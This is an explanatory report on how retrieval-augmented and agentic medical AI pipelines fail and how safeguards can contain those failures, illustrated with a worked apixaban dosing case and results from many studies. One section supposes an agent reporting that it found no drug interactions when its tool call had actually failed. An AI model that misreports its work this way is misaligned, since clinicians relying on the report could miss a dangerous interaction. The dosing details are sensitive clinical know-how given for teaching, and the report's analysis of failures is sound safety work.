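# Containing failures in medical AI pipelines that combine language model agents with retrieval

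## What is an agent and retrieval pipeline in medicine, and what does containing its failures mean?

Medical software increasingly answers questions by combining a retrieval engine with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. The retrieval engine searches a collection of documents, or a patient's record, and returns the passages that look relevant. The LLM then drafts an answer with those passages in its input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the model also chooses and carries out steps, such as a second search or a call to a dose calculator, it is an agent. The pipeline is the whole chain, from the question and the patient's data to the advice that someone sees or acts on.

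A language model alone has only what its training text contained, which may be out of date and includes nothing about the patient. Retrieval can supply current information and details about the patient, but the answer can still be wrong. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as a way to reduce but not eliminate fabricated statements, because the engine can return irrelevant or outdated passages and the model can misuse good ones. It adds that citations can make an answer look evidence-based even when it omits contrary evidence. An error in either component can therefore reach a clinician as confident, cited advice. Containment means stopping an error after it occurs but before it reaches the patient, or limiting the harm if it does.

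Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four properties: it runs in several steps where earlier results affect later ones, it calls outside tools or databases as needed, it keeps a memory of the task between steps, or it divides the work among cooperating modules. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a loop in which the system pursues a goal, acts, observes the result and revises its next step. Under Ahn's definition, a program that always runs one search and then writes one answer is not an agent. The difference matters for safety because, as Ahn points out, the freedom that makes an agent faster also lets one error spread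 across a larger workflow.

### Systems in use in late 2026

The best-documented systems use the medical literature to answer questions. OpenEvidence, a US platform for clinicians, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. The study did not assess whether the answers were right or what happened to patients, and three of its co-authors work for OpenEvidence.

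Other systems search the patient's record. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant they built on the open model Qwen3-235B inside the record system of a Brussels university hospital. It draws on patient data, local clinical documents and medical literature. They report that after a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 staff used it for 14,910 conversations over five months, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. At Sentara Health, a 12-hospital US system, case managers can ask questions about the chart in plain language and click a citation to see the underlying data, according to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*.

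In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient records held in Epic, a widely used record system, and to nine public sources, including the drug-label database DailyMed. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the Epic plugin retrieves patient information, and a separate public-data plugin has no access to charts. Physicians in the company's own evaluation gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1% of responses safe, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). If that percentage applies to the ratings, physicians did not rate the response safe in about 39 cases.

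Vendors are also giving agents more to do. Epic's agents have been able to perform tasks in other companies' applications since October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*), and the company is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The research literature lags behind these products. Xu and colleagues found that most studies of healthcare agents still took place on benchmarks or in other controlled settings.

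### One patient, step by step

A hypothetical 82-year-old man who weighs 68 kg has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to clots and strokes. His doctor wants to prescribe the anticoagulant apixaban, which hinders clotting. This morning's blood test showed a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL. The kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a high value suggests they are working poorly.

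The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a label that sets out how to dose each prescription drug. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, in the revision of April 2025, gives a usual dose of 5 mg twice daily for this condition. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

- age of 80 years or more
- body weight of 60 kg or less
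- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

The man qualifies on age and creatinine, so the correct answer is 2.5 mg twice daily.

The agent first requests the patient's age, weight, recent laboratory results and medication list from his record. The model only writes a structured request. The surrounding code, which Ahn calls the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The agent then writes a search query, such as "apixaban dose atrial fibrillation age 82 creatinine 1.7".

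That query goes to a document index, which engineers built beforehand. They split each label, guideline or paper into passages of, say, a few hundred words. A second model turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At search time the same model embeds the query, and the engine compares it with each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity,

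similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q and p are the embeddings of the query and the passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; the bottom divides out their lengths. The engine ranks the passages by this score and returns the top k, where k is a number that the designers choose, often between three and twenty. Many engines also match exact words, which helps with drug names.

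Small design choices matter at this stage. The apixaban label recommends 2.5 mg twice daily for some atrial fibrillation patients, after hip or knee replacement, and for long-term prevention of repeat clots. If the splitter separates a sentence from its heading, the passage gives the dose without the condition it applies to. The instructions on interacting drugs are several pages later. If the man were also taking the antifungal itraconazole, a search that returned only three passages on dosing could miss the label's advice against combining it with his 2.5 mg dose.

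Documents in the index also go out of date. The April 2025 label lists andexanet alfa as an available antidote for adults who bleed on apixaban. In December 2025 the FDA announced that the manufacturer was voluntarily removing andexanet from the US market, as Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Unsafe Oral Blood-Thinner Antidote Andexanet (ANDEXXA) Finally Withdrawn* (2026) reports. A pipeline that still held the April label could quote it accurately, with a correct citation, and send a clinician looking for a drug no longer on sale.

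Once the passages are in the model's input, the agent may call a tool. For this patient, that could be a calculator that takes age, weight and creatinine and returns a dose. Ahn cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators built for the task cut incorrect responses from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA models. Ahn concludes that validated tools should do the computing and the language model should choose the tool and explain the result. A calculator can still return a wrong dose if it receives wrong numbers.

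The model then drafts a recommendation of apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, with the reasons and a citation to the label. Automatic checks may compare the draft with the record or with a table of permitted doses. Finally, the doctor accepts, changes or rejects the draft.

### How one wrong input changes the dose

Suppose the record query returns an old creatinine value, 1.2 mg/dL from eight months ago, because this morning's result has not yet reached the table that the agent searches. With the old value, the man meets only the age criterion, so the same rule gives 5 mg twice daily. That is double the correct dose and raises his risk of bleeding. Every later step still works as designed. The engine finds the right passage, the calculator applies the right rule and the citation supports the stated thresholds, so the draft looks the same as a correct one.

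A passage about the wrong drug does its damage in another way. Rivaroxaban belongs to the same class of anticoagulants as apixaban, and the two labels open with nearly identical boxed warnings and share several uses, so a similarity score may barely separate them. Their dosing rules differ, however. For atrial fibrillation, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for rivaroxaban, revised in March 2026, ties the dose to creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Patients above 50 mL/min take 20 mg once daily; those at or below 50 take 15 mg once daily. For a man, the widely used Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates clearance as

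(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

With this morning's creatinine the patient's clearance is (58 × 68) / (72 × 1.7), or about 32 mL/min.

If the model overlooks the drug name, it might recommend apixaban 15 mg once daily, three times the correct daily total. A pharmacist would probably notice, since the adult tablets contain 2.5 or 5 mg. The error would be harder to spot if the draft used only rivaroxaban's threshold and lowered the apixaban dose whenever clearance was 50 or less. This patient would still get the correct dose, 2.5 mg twice daily. But a man of the same age and weight whose creatinine really is 1.2 has a clearance of about 46, so the draft would halve his dose, while apixaban's own rule keeps him at 5 mg twice daily. He would get less protection against stroke than the labeled dose would provide.

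### Error, failure and harm

An error is a wrong input or output at any one step, such as the old creatinine value or the rivaroxaban passage. A failure occurs when the pipeline as a whole gives wrong advice. Harm is injury to the patient, here a bleed or a stroke.

An error does not always lead to a failure. If the 82-year-old's pipeline used both the old creatinine and rivaroxaban's threshold, the two mistakes would cancel out and it would still give the correct dose, 2.5 mg twice daily. The pipeline would pass a test that scored only final answers, which is one reason to also evaluate, as Ahn advises, the choice of tools, the values passed to them and the relevance of the evidence.

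Not every failure leads to harm. Ahn describes a test by Ferber and colleagues of a GPT-4-era cancer decision-support agent on 20 fictional patients. Of 245 units of its responses, 223 were clinically correct and six were potentially harmful. Because no real patients were involved, the test cannot show how many such answers a clinician would have acted on.

Prevention keeps an error from arising, for example by updating the index whenever a label changes or by making the record query always select the newest laboratory result. Containment starts once the error exists. A rule that holds any draft based on a creatinine value more than 30 days old would contain the stale result, as would a pharmacist who looked up the latest test. A repeat blood test a week later would contain it less completely, because the man would already have taken the higher dose for seven days.

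Containing a failure can also cause harm. The apixaban label has a boxed warning that stopping the drug early increases the risk of clots. If a safeguard blocks a renewal because the dose is doubtful, and the patient runs out of tablets, the block can do more harm than the dose would have.

### Sensitivity, specificity and coverage

Three measures describe how well a safeguard performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. Coverage is the share of all cases the system answers without declining or passing them to a person.

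Imagine 100 drafts, 10 of them dangerous, and a check that sends every flagged draft to a pharmacist.

| Setting of the check | Dangerous drafts flagged | Harmless drafts flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Coverage | Dangerous drafts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 90% | 83% | 2 |
| Stricter | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 90% | 70% | 64% | 1 |
| Flag everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

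Moving from the looser to the stricter setting catches one more dangerous draft but also raises 18 more false alarms. High sensitivity means little without the specificity or coverage, because a check that flags every draft would have perfect sensitivity and still be useless.

The balance also depends on how common dangerous drafts are. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 are dangerous, the looser setting still catches eight, but it flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The pharmacist sees about 12 false alarms for every dangerous draft caught.

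### Where a safeguard can sit

Before retrieval, code can check whether the creatinine result is recent and in the expected units, and identify which drug the question concerns. It can then restrict the search to current documents about that drug, which would keep the rivaroxaban label out of the results.

A safeguard can inspect what one component passes to the next. It might check that each returned passage names apixaban, or that the creatinine value sent to the calculator matches the record. These checks can often be deterministic gates, which are ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input and can block, correct or escalate an output.

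The pipeline can check the finished draft before displaying it. Comparing the draft with a table of permitted doses would stop apixaban 15 mg once daily, wherever the mistake began. The clinician is the last check and can examine the patient, phone the laboratory or remember that his kidney function has been getting worse.

A safeguard placed later in the pipeline can catch more kinds of error, but only if it has information that the earlier steps lacked. Suppose the check before display recalculates the 82-year-old's dose from the values in the draft. Using his age, his weight of 68 kg and the old creatinine of 1.2, it confirms 5 mg twice daily. The arithmetic is right, but the dose is still double what he needs. To catch the mistake, the check would have to fetch the creatinine again from the laboratory system, or at least look at the date of the old value.

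## How do retrieval errors reach the answer?

A retrieval error affects the answer only if the model relies on a bad search result or cannot answer correctly without a passage that the search missed. The final answer alone does not show which of these happened, so for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a RAG pipeline, from the retrieved passages to the statements in the answer. The experts made 80,502 judgments on 200 questions.

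The team tested GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. Both were released in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products.

Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform. The other half imitated the US medical licensing exam, whose questions describe a case at length. Each model answered every question once with retrieval and once without. Every question also had a list of must-have statements, the facts that a correct answer has to contain.

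### What went wrong at each stage

The engine searched research abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and passed on the 16 highest-ranked passages. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. Only 22% of the passages met that standard, and on average the 16 passages together supported only a third of the must-have statements. For 31% of the questions, the engine found nothing relevant. That share was 37% for exam-style questions and 25% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the dense clinical detail in the exam cases hindered the search.

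The models then had to pick out the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. In the table, precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited. The last four rows compare each model's answers with and without retrieval.

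| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 43% |
| Recall | 49% | 28% |
| Change in answers free of factual errors | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Change in correct statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Change in must-have statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, or 12 fewer answers out of 200. Llama's share fell by one point, or two answers, which is too few to mean much. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the same expert judged all four answers to each question, so the comparison between answers is more reliable than the absolute percentages.

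Some of the errors are easy to trace. Without retrieval, GPT-4o classified 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal. With retrieval, it took an upper limit of 25 ng/mL from a passage that did not fit the question and classified the same result as abnormal. Asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as the standard adult dose. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search engine returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

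### The chance of a wrong answer

Let R mean that retrieval supplied the evidence a question needs, and W that the answer is wrong. The overall chance of a wrong answer is then

P(W) = P(R) × P(W | R) + P(not R) × P(W | not R),

where P(W | R) is the chance of a wrong answer when retrieval succeeds, and P(W | not R) is the chance when it fails.

Suppose that retrieval succeeds for 69% of questions, the share for which the engine in the experts' study found at least one relevant passage. Suppose also, with rates invented for illustration, that the model answers wrongly 10% of the time when retrieval succeeds and 30% of the time when it fails. The overall error rate is then 0.69 × 0.10 + 0.31 × 0.30, or about 16%. An engine that failed on only 10% of questions would lower it to 12%. Even with a perfect engine, the rate would be 10%, because the model would still misread or ignore good evidence.

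Models can make errors even when retrieval works. *Position: CARE-RAG* describes tests on the guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, in which models still made errors when researchers gave them the authoritative passages directly.

The 69% is also a generous estimate of success, because the questions averaged almost ten must-have statements each and a relevant passage might support only one of them.

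A model without retrieval gets many answers right from memory, so retrieval lowers the error rate only if it prevents more errors than it adds. The completeness results show how it can do more harm than good. When a retrieved passage supported a must-have statement and Llama cited that passage, coverage rose from 50.5% without retrieval to 56.9% with it. When no passage supported the statement, coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. The gain and the loss are about the same size, but the loss applied to two-thirds of the statements and the gain to less than a third.

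### Do irrelevant passages cause the errors?

Kim and colleagues also traced individual statements to the passages the models cited for them. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 2.9% of its statements were wrong, compared with 4.8% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the rates were 6.2% and 14.5%.

The comparison cannot establish that irrelevant passages cause Llama's error rate to more than double, because some questions are harder for both the engine and the model. A rare disease may have few good passages in the index and may also be a subject on which the model answers poorly without retrieval. Statements about it would then have more irrelevant citations and more errors even if the passages had no effect on the model's output.

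The model also chooses its own citations. It may write a false statement from memory and attach whichever passage looks closest, in which case the passage did not cause the error. Llama's error rate when it cited a source from outside the retrieved passages supports this explanation, since 15.0% of those statements were wrong, almost the same as with an irrelevant passage. The lack of good evidence may have raised the error rate, and the irrelevant passage may have added little.

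Comparing the same facts with and without retrieval gives better evidence of cause. In such a comparison, Llama dropped from 51.3% to 44.8% on unsupported statements. The statements were the same both times, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the drop. The passages lacked the needed evidence, so the retrieved text most likely distracted the model from facts it would otherwise have included. Part of the change could still be chance, because the models' settings allowed some randomness and each model answered only once per condition. To measure the effect on factual errors directly, researchers would have to keep each question fixed, swap relevant passages for irrelevant ones, and repeat the test several times.

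### When the search misses the guideline

Primary care guidelines are particularly hard to search because doctors ask about patients, while the guidelines are mostly about conditions. In the bachelor's thesis *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, from Delft University of Technology, Apawti (2026) tested this with questions built from the protocols of the Dutch college of general practitioners. A language model labeled the errors, and Apawti notes that a ten-week schedule left little time for human checking.

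The pipeline retrieved five passages per question and used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to write the answers. Factual questions asked for something the guideline states outright, such as a diagnostic criterion, while clinical questions described a patient. The labeling model recorded a missed retrieval if the passages contained less than 80% of the claims in the reference answer. This happened for 19 factual questions (10%) and 61 clinical ones (31%). The percentages correspond to totals of 194 factual and 195 clinical questions, but the counts in the thesis's charts add up to 192 and 198. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

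In one clinical case, the answer needed safety-netting advice, which tells a patient when to come back or seek urgent help. The engine returned passages about the characteristics of influenza, which were on topic but lacked the instructions the doctor needed.

Missed retrieval often came with fabricated content, which the thesis defines as an answer in which the retrieved passages support less than 80% of the claims. Of the 61 clinical questions with missed retrieval, 38 (62%) also had fabricated content, compared with 20 (about 15%) of the remaining clinical questions. The gap was similar for factual questions, at 63% against about 9%.

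Apawti presents this as evidence that retrieval failures cascade into the answer. That is plausible, but the definitions account for part of the overlap. If the search misses the passage that gives a dose and the model supplies the right dose from memory, the labeling model still marks the dose as unsupported. The 38 answers therefore went beyond their evidence, but some may have been correct. A doctor would have difficulty telling which, because the passages beside the answer would not show whether it was right.

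### Outdated and contradictory evidence

A passage can be about the right drug and disease and still be obsolete. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an opinion piece by the student Alex Knapp, gives the example of stents for stable angina, which is predictable chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Doctors long assumed that opening the artery was necessary, until the large COURAGE trial challenged the practice. In the first years after that trial, a search would have found more papers in favor of stenting than against it. Knapp argues that cosine similarity measures whether a paper matches the topic of a question but does not detect whether later research has overturned the paper.

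Retrieval can easily miss newer evidence when older papers outnumber it. For example, an index might hold 40 older papers that support a treatment and four newer ones that refute it, all equally similar to the question. If the search engine returns ten of the 44 at random, the model will receive fewer than one of the newer papers on average, and in about a third of searches it will receive none.

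When the engine does return both sides, the model has to reconcile them. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Falcon3, Gemma-3, GPT-OSS, Med-LLaMA3 and Mixtral do this. The models answered six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines listed by the Australian drug regulator, covering uses, warnings, interactions, dosing, precautions during treatment and side effects. They had to answer from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and the regulator's consumer leaflets supplied the reference answers.

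The team built three sets of abstracts for each question. The first contained the abstracts that ranked highest on a score combining similarity to the question, variety and recency. The second contained the abstracts that contradicted the rest of the pool most, and the third contained those that contradicted it least. To find contradictions, a program paired similar sentences from different abstracts, and a second model estimated the probability that each pair conflicted. The contradiction score for two abstracts was the highest probability for any pair of their sentences.

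Javadi and colleagues found that contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. Sensible Medicine reports that accuracy fell by up to 20%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because an automatic classifier chose the contradictory abstracts. Two abstracts may seem to conflict when one describes a study of children and the other a study of adults, and a good answer would explain the difference.

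Giving more weight to recent papers would help with reversals such as the one on stents, but it could also let a small new study outrank a large older trial. Study quality also matters, and in July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledged that AI systems gloss over differences in quality when they summarize several sources. The company now displays a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each answer, adapted from GRADE, a method that the World Health Organization and most major guideline writers use. The grade covers only the cited studies, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether the search missed a newer trial.

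### True evidence about the wrong drug

The rivaroxaban passage in the apixaban example illustrates what Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, call by that name: an answer presents evidence about one drug as if it were about another. For example, a doctor might ask how often apixaban causes serious bleeding and get a figure from a rivaroxaban trial, with a link to the paper. The paper exists and contains the figure, so an automatic check that tests only whether each claim has a source will approve the answer.

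One study tested 13 models with documents arranged to encourage misattribution. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this mistake in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training were not safer, and some reached 86.7%. Removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents eliminated the misattributions, but the models invented claims instead.

Error rates from a test designed to provoke errors are a poor guide to daily use. Caruzzo and colleagues evaluated a RAG system already in service, using 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and found the error in 7.8% of them (about 58 pairs). The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have few published studies, so papers on older, related drugs probably fill more of the search results. Doctors are also less likely to know the right figures for a new drug from experience. A separate check of whether the cited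 evidence was about the drug in the question caught nearly all of these errors.

These are accidental search errors, but false information in the documents themselves can have a similar effect. In tests of 20 language models, errors in realistic-looking hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations did, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026).

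### Real citations with wrong summaries

Fabricated references used to be the best-known failure of medical chatbots. In the experts' study of 200 questions, GPT-4o generated 10% of its references itself instead of taking them from the retrieved passages, and Llama generated 38%. Kim and colleagues could not verify 13% of the references GPT-4o generated itself and 77% of those Llama did. Overall, about one in 70 of GPT-4o's references was unverifiable, compared with more than one in four of Llama's.

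OpenEvidence seems to have largely solved the problem of fabricated citations. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They assessed whether the references existed and what kind they were, but did not test whether the references supported the claims beside them.

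*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that the platform avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. The platform's accuracy was highest on structured questions that guidelines cover and varied in complex cases.

The same problem affects questions about medication. Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific drug-therapy questions and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, the team found inaccuracies in both the answers and the tool's summaries of its sources. Also according to the notice, earlier research had largely overlooked errors in source summaries. A doctor who clicks a citation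 and sees a real paper on the right topic may not read the relevant passage, which is the only way to catch the mistake.

Doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty, where they are least prepared to notice retrieval errors. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to the platform concerned non-surgical topics.

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can mislead a patient even when every sentence accurately reflects its source. For instance, a patient who asks only about the bleeding risk of apixaban might get a correct list of dangers that omits the boxed warning about stopping the drug early. Comparing each sentence with its source would not catch the omission.

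### Where retrieval helps

Retrieval improved some results in the experts' study even without changes to the pipeline. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval and 62.0% with 32 retrieved passages. GPT-4o improved on MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, but retrieval lowered its scores on three others where it had scored between 86% and 93% without it. Extra text seems to help most when the model has little relevant knowledge, and to distract it when it can already answer correctly.

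Kim and colleagues then added two steps to the pipeline. The first was a filter, a version of Llama that they had trained on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. The second was query rewriting, in which the model drafts an answer and the engine uses that draft as the search query. Because the draft contains medical terms, its wording is closer to a textbook's than a patient's description is. With rewritten queries, the share of passages that the filter rated relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

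With both steps, Llama scored 12 points higher on MedMCQA and 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA than it did without retrieval, but it still answered almost four in five MedXpertQA questions wrong. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same benchmarks and did not improve on the other three. These are the best results across several settings for the number of passages, so a hospital that had to fix the number in advance might gain less.

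Filtering passages and rewriting queries also carry risks. In testing, the filter discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and about 40% of those it kept were irrelevant. The discarded passages could include a warning about a drug interaction. Query rewriting depends on the first draft, so if the draft names the wrong disease, the engine will search for evidence about that disease. An agent that repeats the cycle can drift further from the original question.

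Tools with retrieval have also done well against other systems. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came first, with ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. One question most tools got wrong was about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline lists smoking, based on expert consensus and weak studies, but most tools answered with better-known conditions such as diabetes. A tool has to find the specific guideline and also follow it over a more familiar association. The tools differed in both retrieval and underlying model, so the ranking cannot separate the effects of the two.

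### General models against specialized clinical tools

That limitation also affects the most disputed comparison of 2026. In June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical center, published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared two specialized products (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) with three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a long-established clinical reference. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the general models outperformed the specialized products on all three of the study's tests.

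Two of the tests drew 500 questions from the public benchmarks HealthBench and MedQA, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians took part in the grading. Each answer went to three of them, who rated its correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system had produced it.

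Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak they found this last test the most convincing. Ghassemi added that an overall ranking favors general models because they write more fluently. UpToDate criticized the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and says the researchers disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

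A later preprint reached the opposite result. Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy and source quality, as Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026) reports. The preprint used more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence users, which the company provided. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence also helped develop the data collection and paid the physicians. Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, the preprint's lead author, suggested that the choice of questions might explain why the two studies disagree. People who already use a search tool may ask the kind of questions it answers well.

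The *Nature Medicine* study is more independent, since the company had no part in it, while the preprint has a larger set of real questions. Neither isolates the effect of retrieval, because the products differ in their underlying models and writing style as well as in how they search. A general model could therefore outperform a specialized tool even if the tool retrieved better evidence. To find out whether its own search engine helps, a hospital would need to run the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, and have clinicians check the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

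## How does an agent's mistake spread to later steps?

An agent may search several times, call a calculator and keep notes, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones. An early mistake can therefore change which evidence the agent looks for, as well as how the model uses it. In a pipeline that searches once and then writes its answer, a bad passage can affect only the answer.

### A wrong reading of the chart

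The old creatinine value that doubled the 82-year-old's apixaban dose could also affect the agent's next search. If the agent put it in the query, the engine would look for passages about patients whose kidneys work fairly well. Later searches, on drug interactions or follow-up tests, would not mention kidney disease, so their results would be unlikely to cast doubt on the old value.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, estimated the effect of one such error. The experiment used simulated tools for weather, calendar and medical tasks, including one that fetched a patient's record and one that checked two drugs for an interaction. After each model wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier or a related drug. The model then received the result of the altered call and continued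 the task.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same task and model, the swap raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The models solved 516 of the tasks without the swap and failed 286 of those (55%) with it. Some of these reversals were chance, because the models also solved 47 tasks with the swap that they had failed without it. In 157 of the 286 failures, the model never repeated the call with the right detail.

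The seven models compared here, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are all old, and newer ones may detect more errors. Two of the seven seldom completed a valid tool call, which is the only reason they seemed almost unaffected. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt.

Misreadings may also stay hidden longer than fabrications. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures of general-purpose agents back to their origin. The first visible symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after an agent misread an observation and 5 steps after it fabricated a fact. The difference is tentative because it is based on only 10 misreadings and 25 fabrications.

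### A poor first search

An agent that finds nothing useful can write a new query and try again. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for up to three rounds. In each round, the search engine picks 2,000 candidates from about 350,000 page images of medical papers, and a language model cuts them to 100. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, views the ten best pages and reads summaries of the best 20. It then either answers the question or writes a new query and notes on what it has found so far.

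The system answered 79.4% of 1,273 exam-style questions correctly, which leaves about 262 errors. One rater assigned each error a single main cause.

| Main cause | Share of errors | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss: no relevant page among the final 100 | 35.9% | 94 |
| Filter miss: the filter dropped a relevant page | 19.7% | 52 |
| Misreading: the model had a relevant page but reasoned wrongly | 29.5% | 77 |
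| Drift: a new query moved off topic | 14.9% | 39 |

The definitions of a retrieval miss and a filter miss overlap, because a filter that drops the only relevant page also leaves no relevant page among the final 100. The combined share of the two misses, about 56%, is therefore more reliable than the split between them. All the figures come from one run.

Drift is the only one of these causes that requires repeated searching, but searching again still helped overall. Allowing up to three rounds raised the score from 75.8% to 77.6%, and carrying notes from round to round raised it to 79.4%. The second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left after the first, and the third corrected only about 2.5%, so most early errors survived.

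One of the system's successes also shows how drift can start. The question was which side effect of hydroxychloroquine most needs monitoring in a woman with lupus. The first round returned pages on the drug's uses and dosing, so the model wrote a new query about screening for retinal toxicity. Retinal toxicity was the right answer, but the model had put it in the query before the search had returned any evidence for it. A wrong guess, such as liver damage, would have steered the search in the same way.

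### A failed tool call that looks like a finding

A tool that checks for drug interactions needs the names of two drugs. If the agent supplies only apixaban, the tool may return an error or an empty list. The model might then write that it found no interactions, although no check took place. If the patient also takes itraconazole, that statement would hide a dangerous interaction.

Tool calls that omit a required parameter can be very common. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited their own entry in a competition on treatment decisions. Their agent could query sources such as drug labels while answering 2,079 multiple-choice questions. They logged 342,515 calls that failed because a required parameter was missing, about 165 per question and more than 99% of all failed calls.

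The team's entry still scored 69.6% on the competition's hidden test set, so the model probably answered many questions from memory. A count of failed calls cannot show how many wrong answers they caused, but the failures mean that a citation-style explanation from such an agent may rest on far less evidence than a reader would assume.

The audit also found that the agent chose a different answer letter in 154 of 155 repeated questions. Demirhan and colleagues interpret this as extreme instability, but random guessing among four options would give the same letter about a quarter of the time, or in roughly 39 of the 155. So few matches suggest that the options may have changed or been reordered between repeats, in which case a different letter could stand for the same answer.

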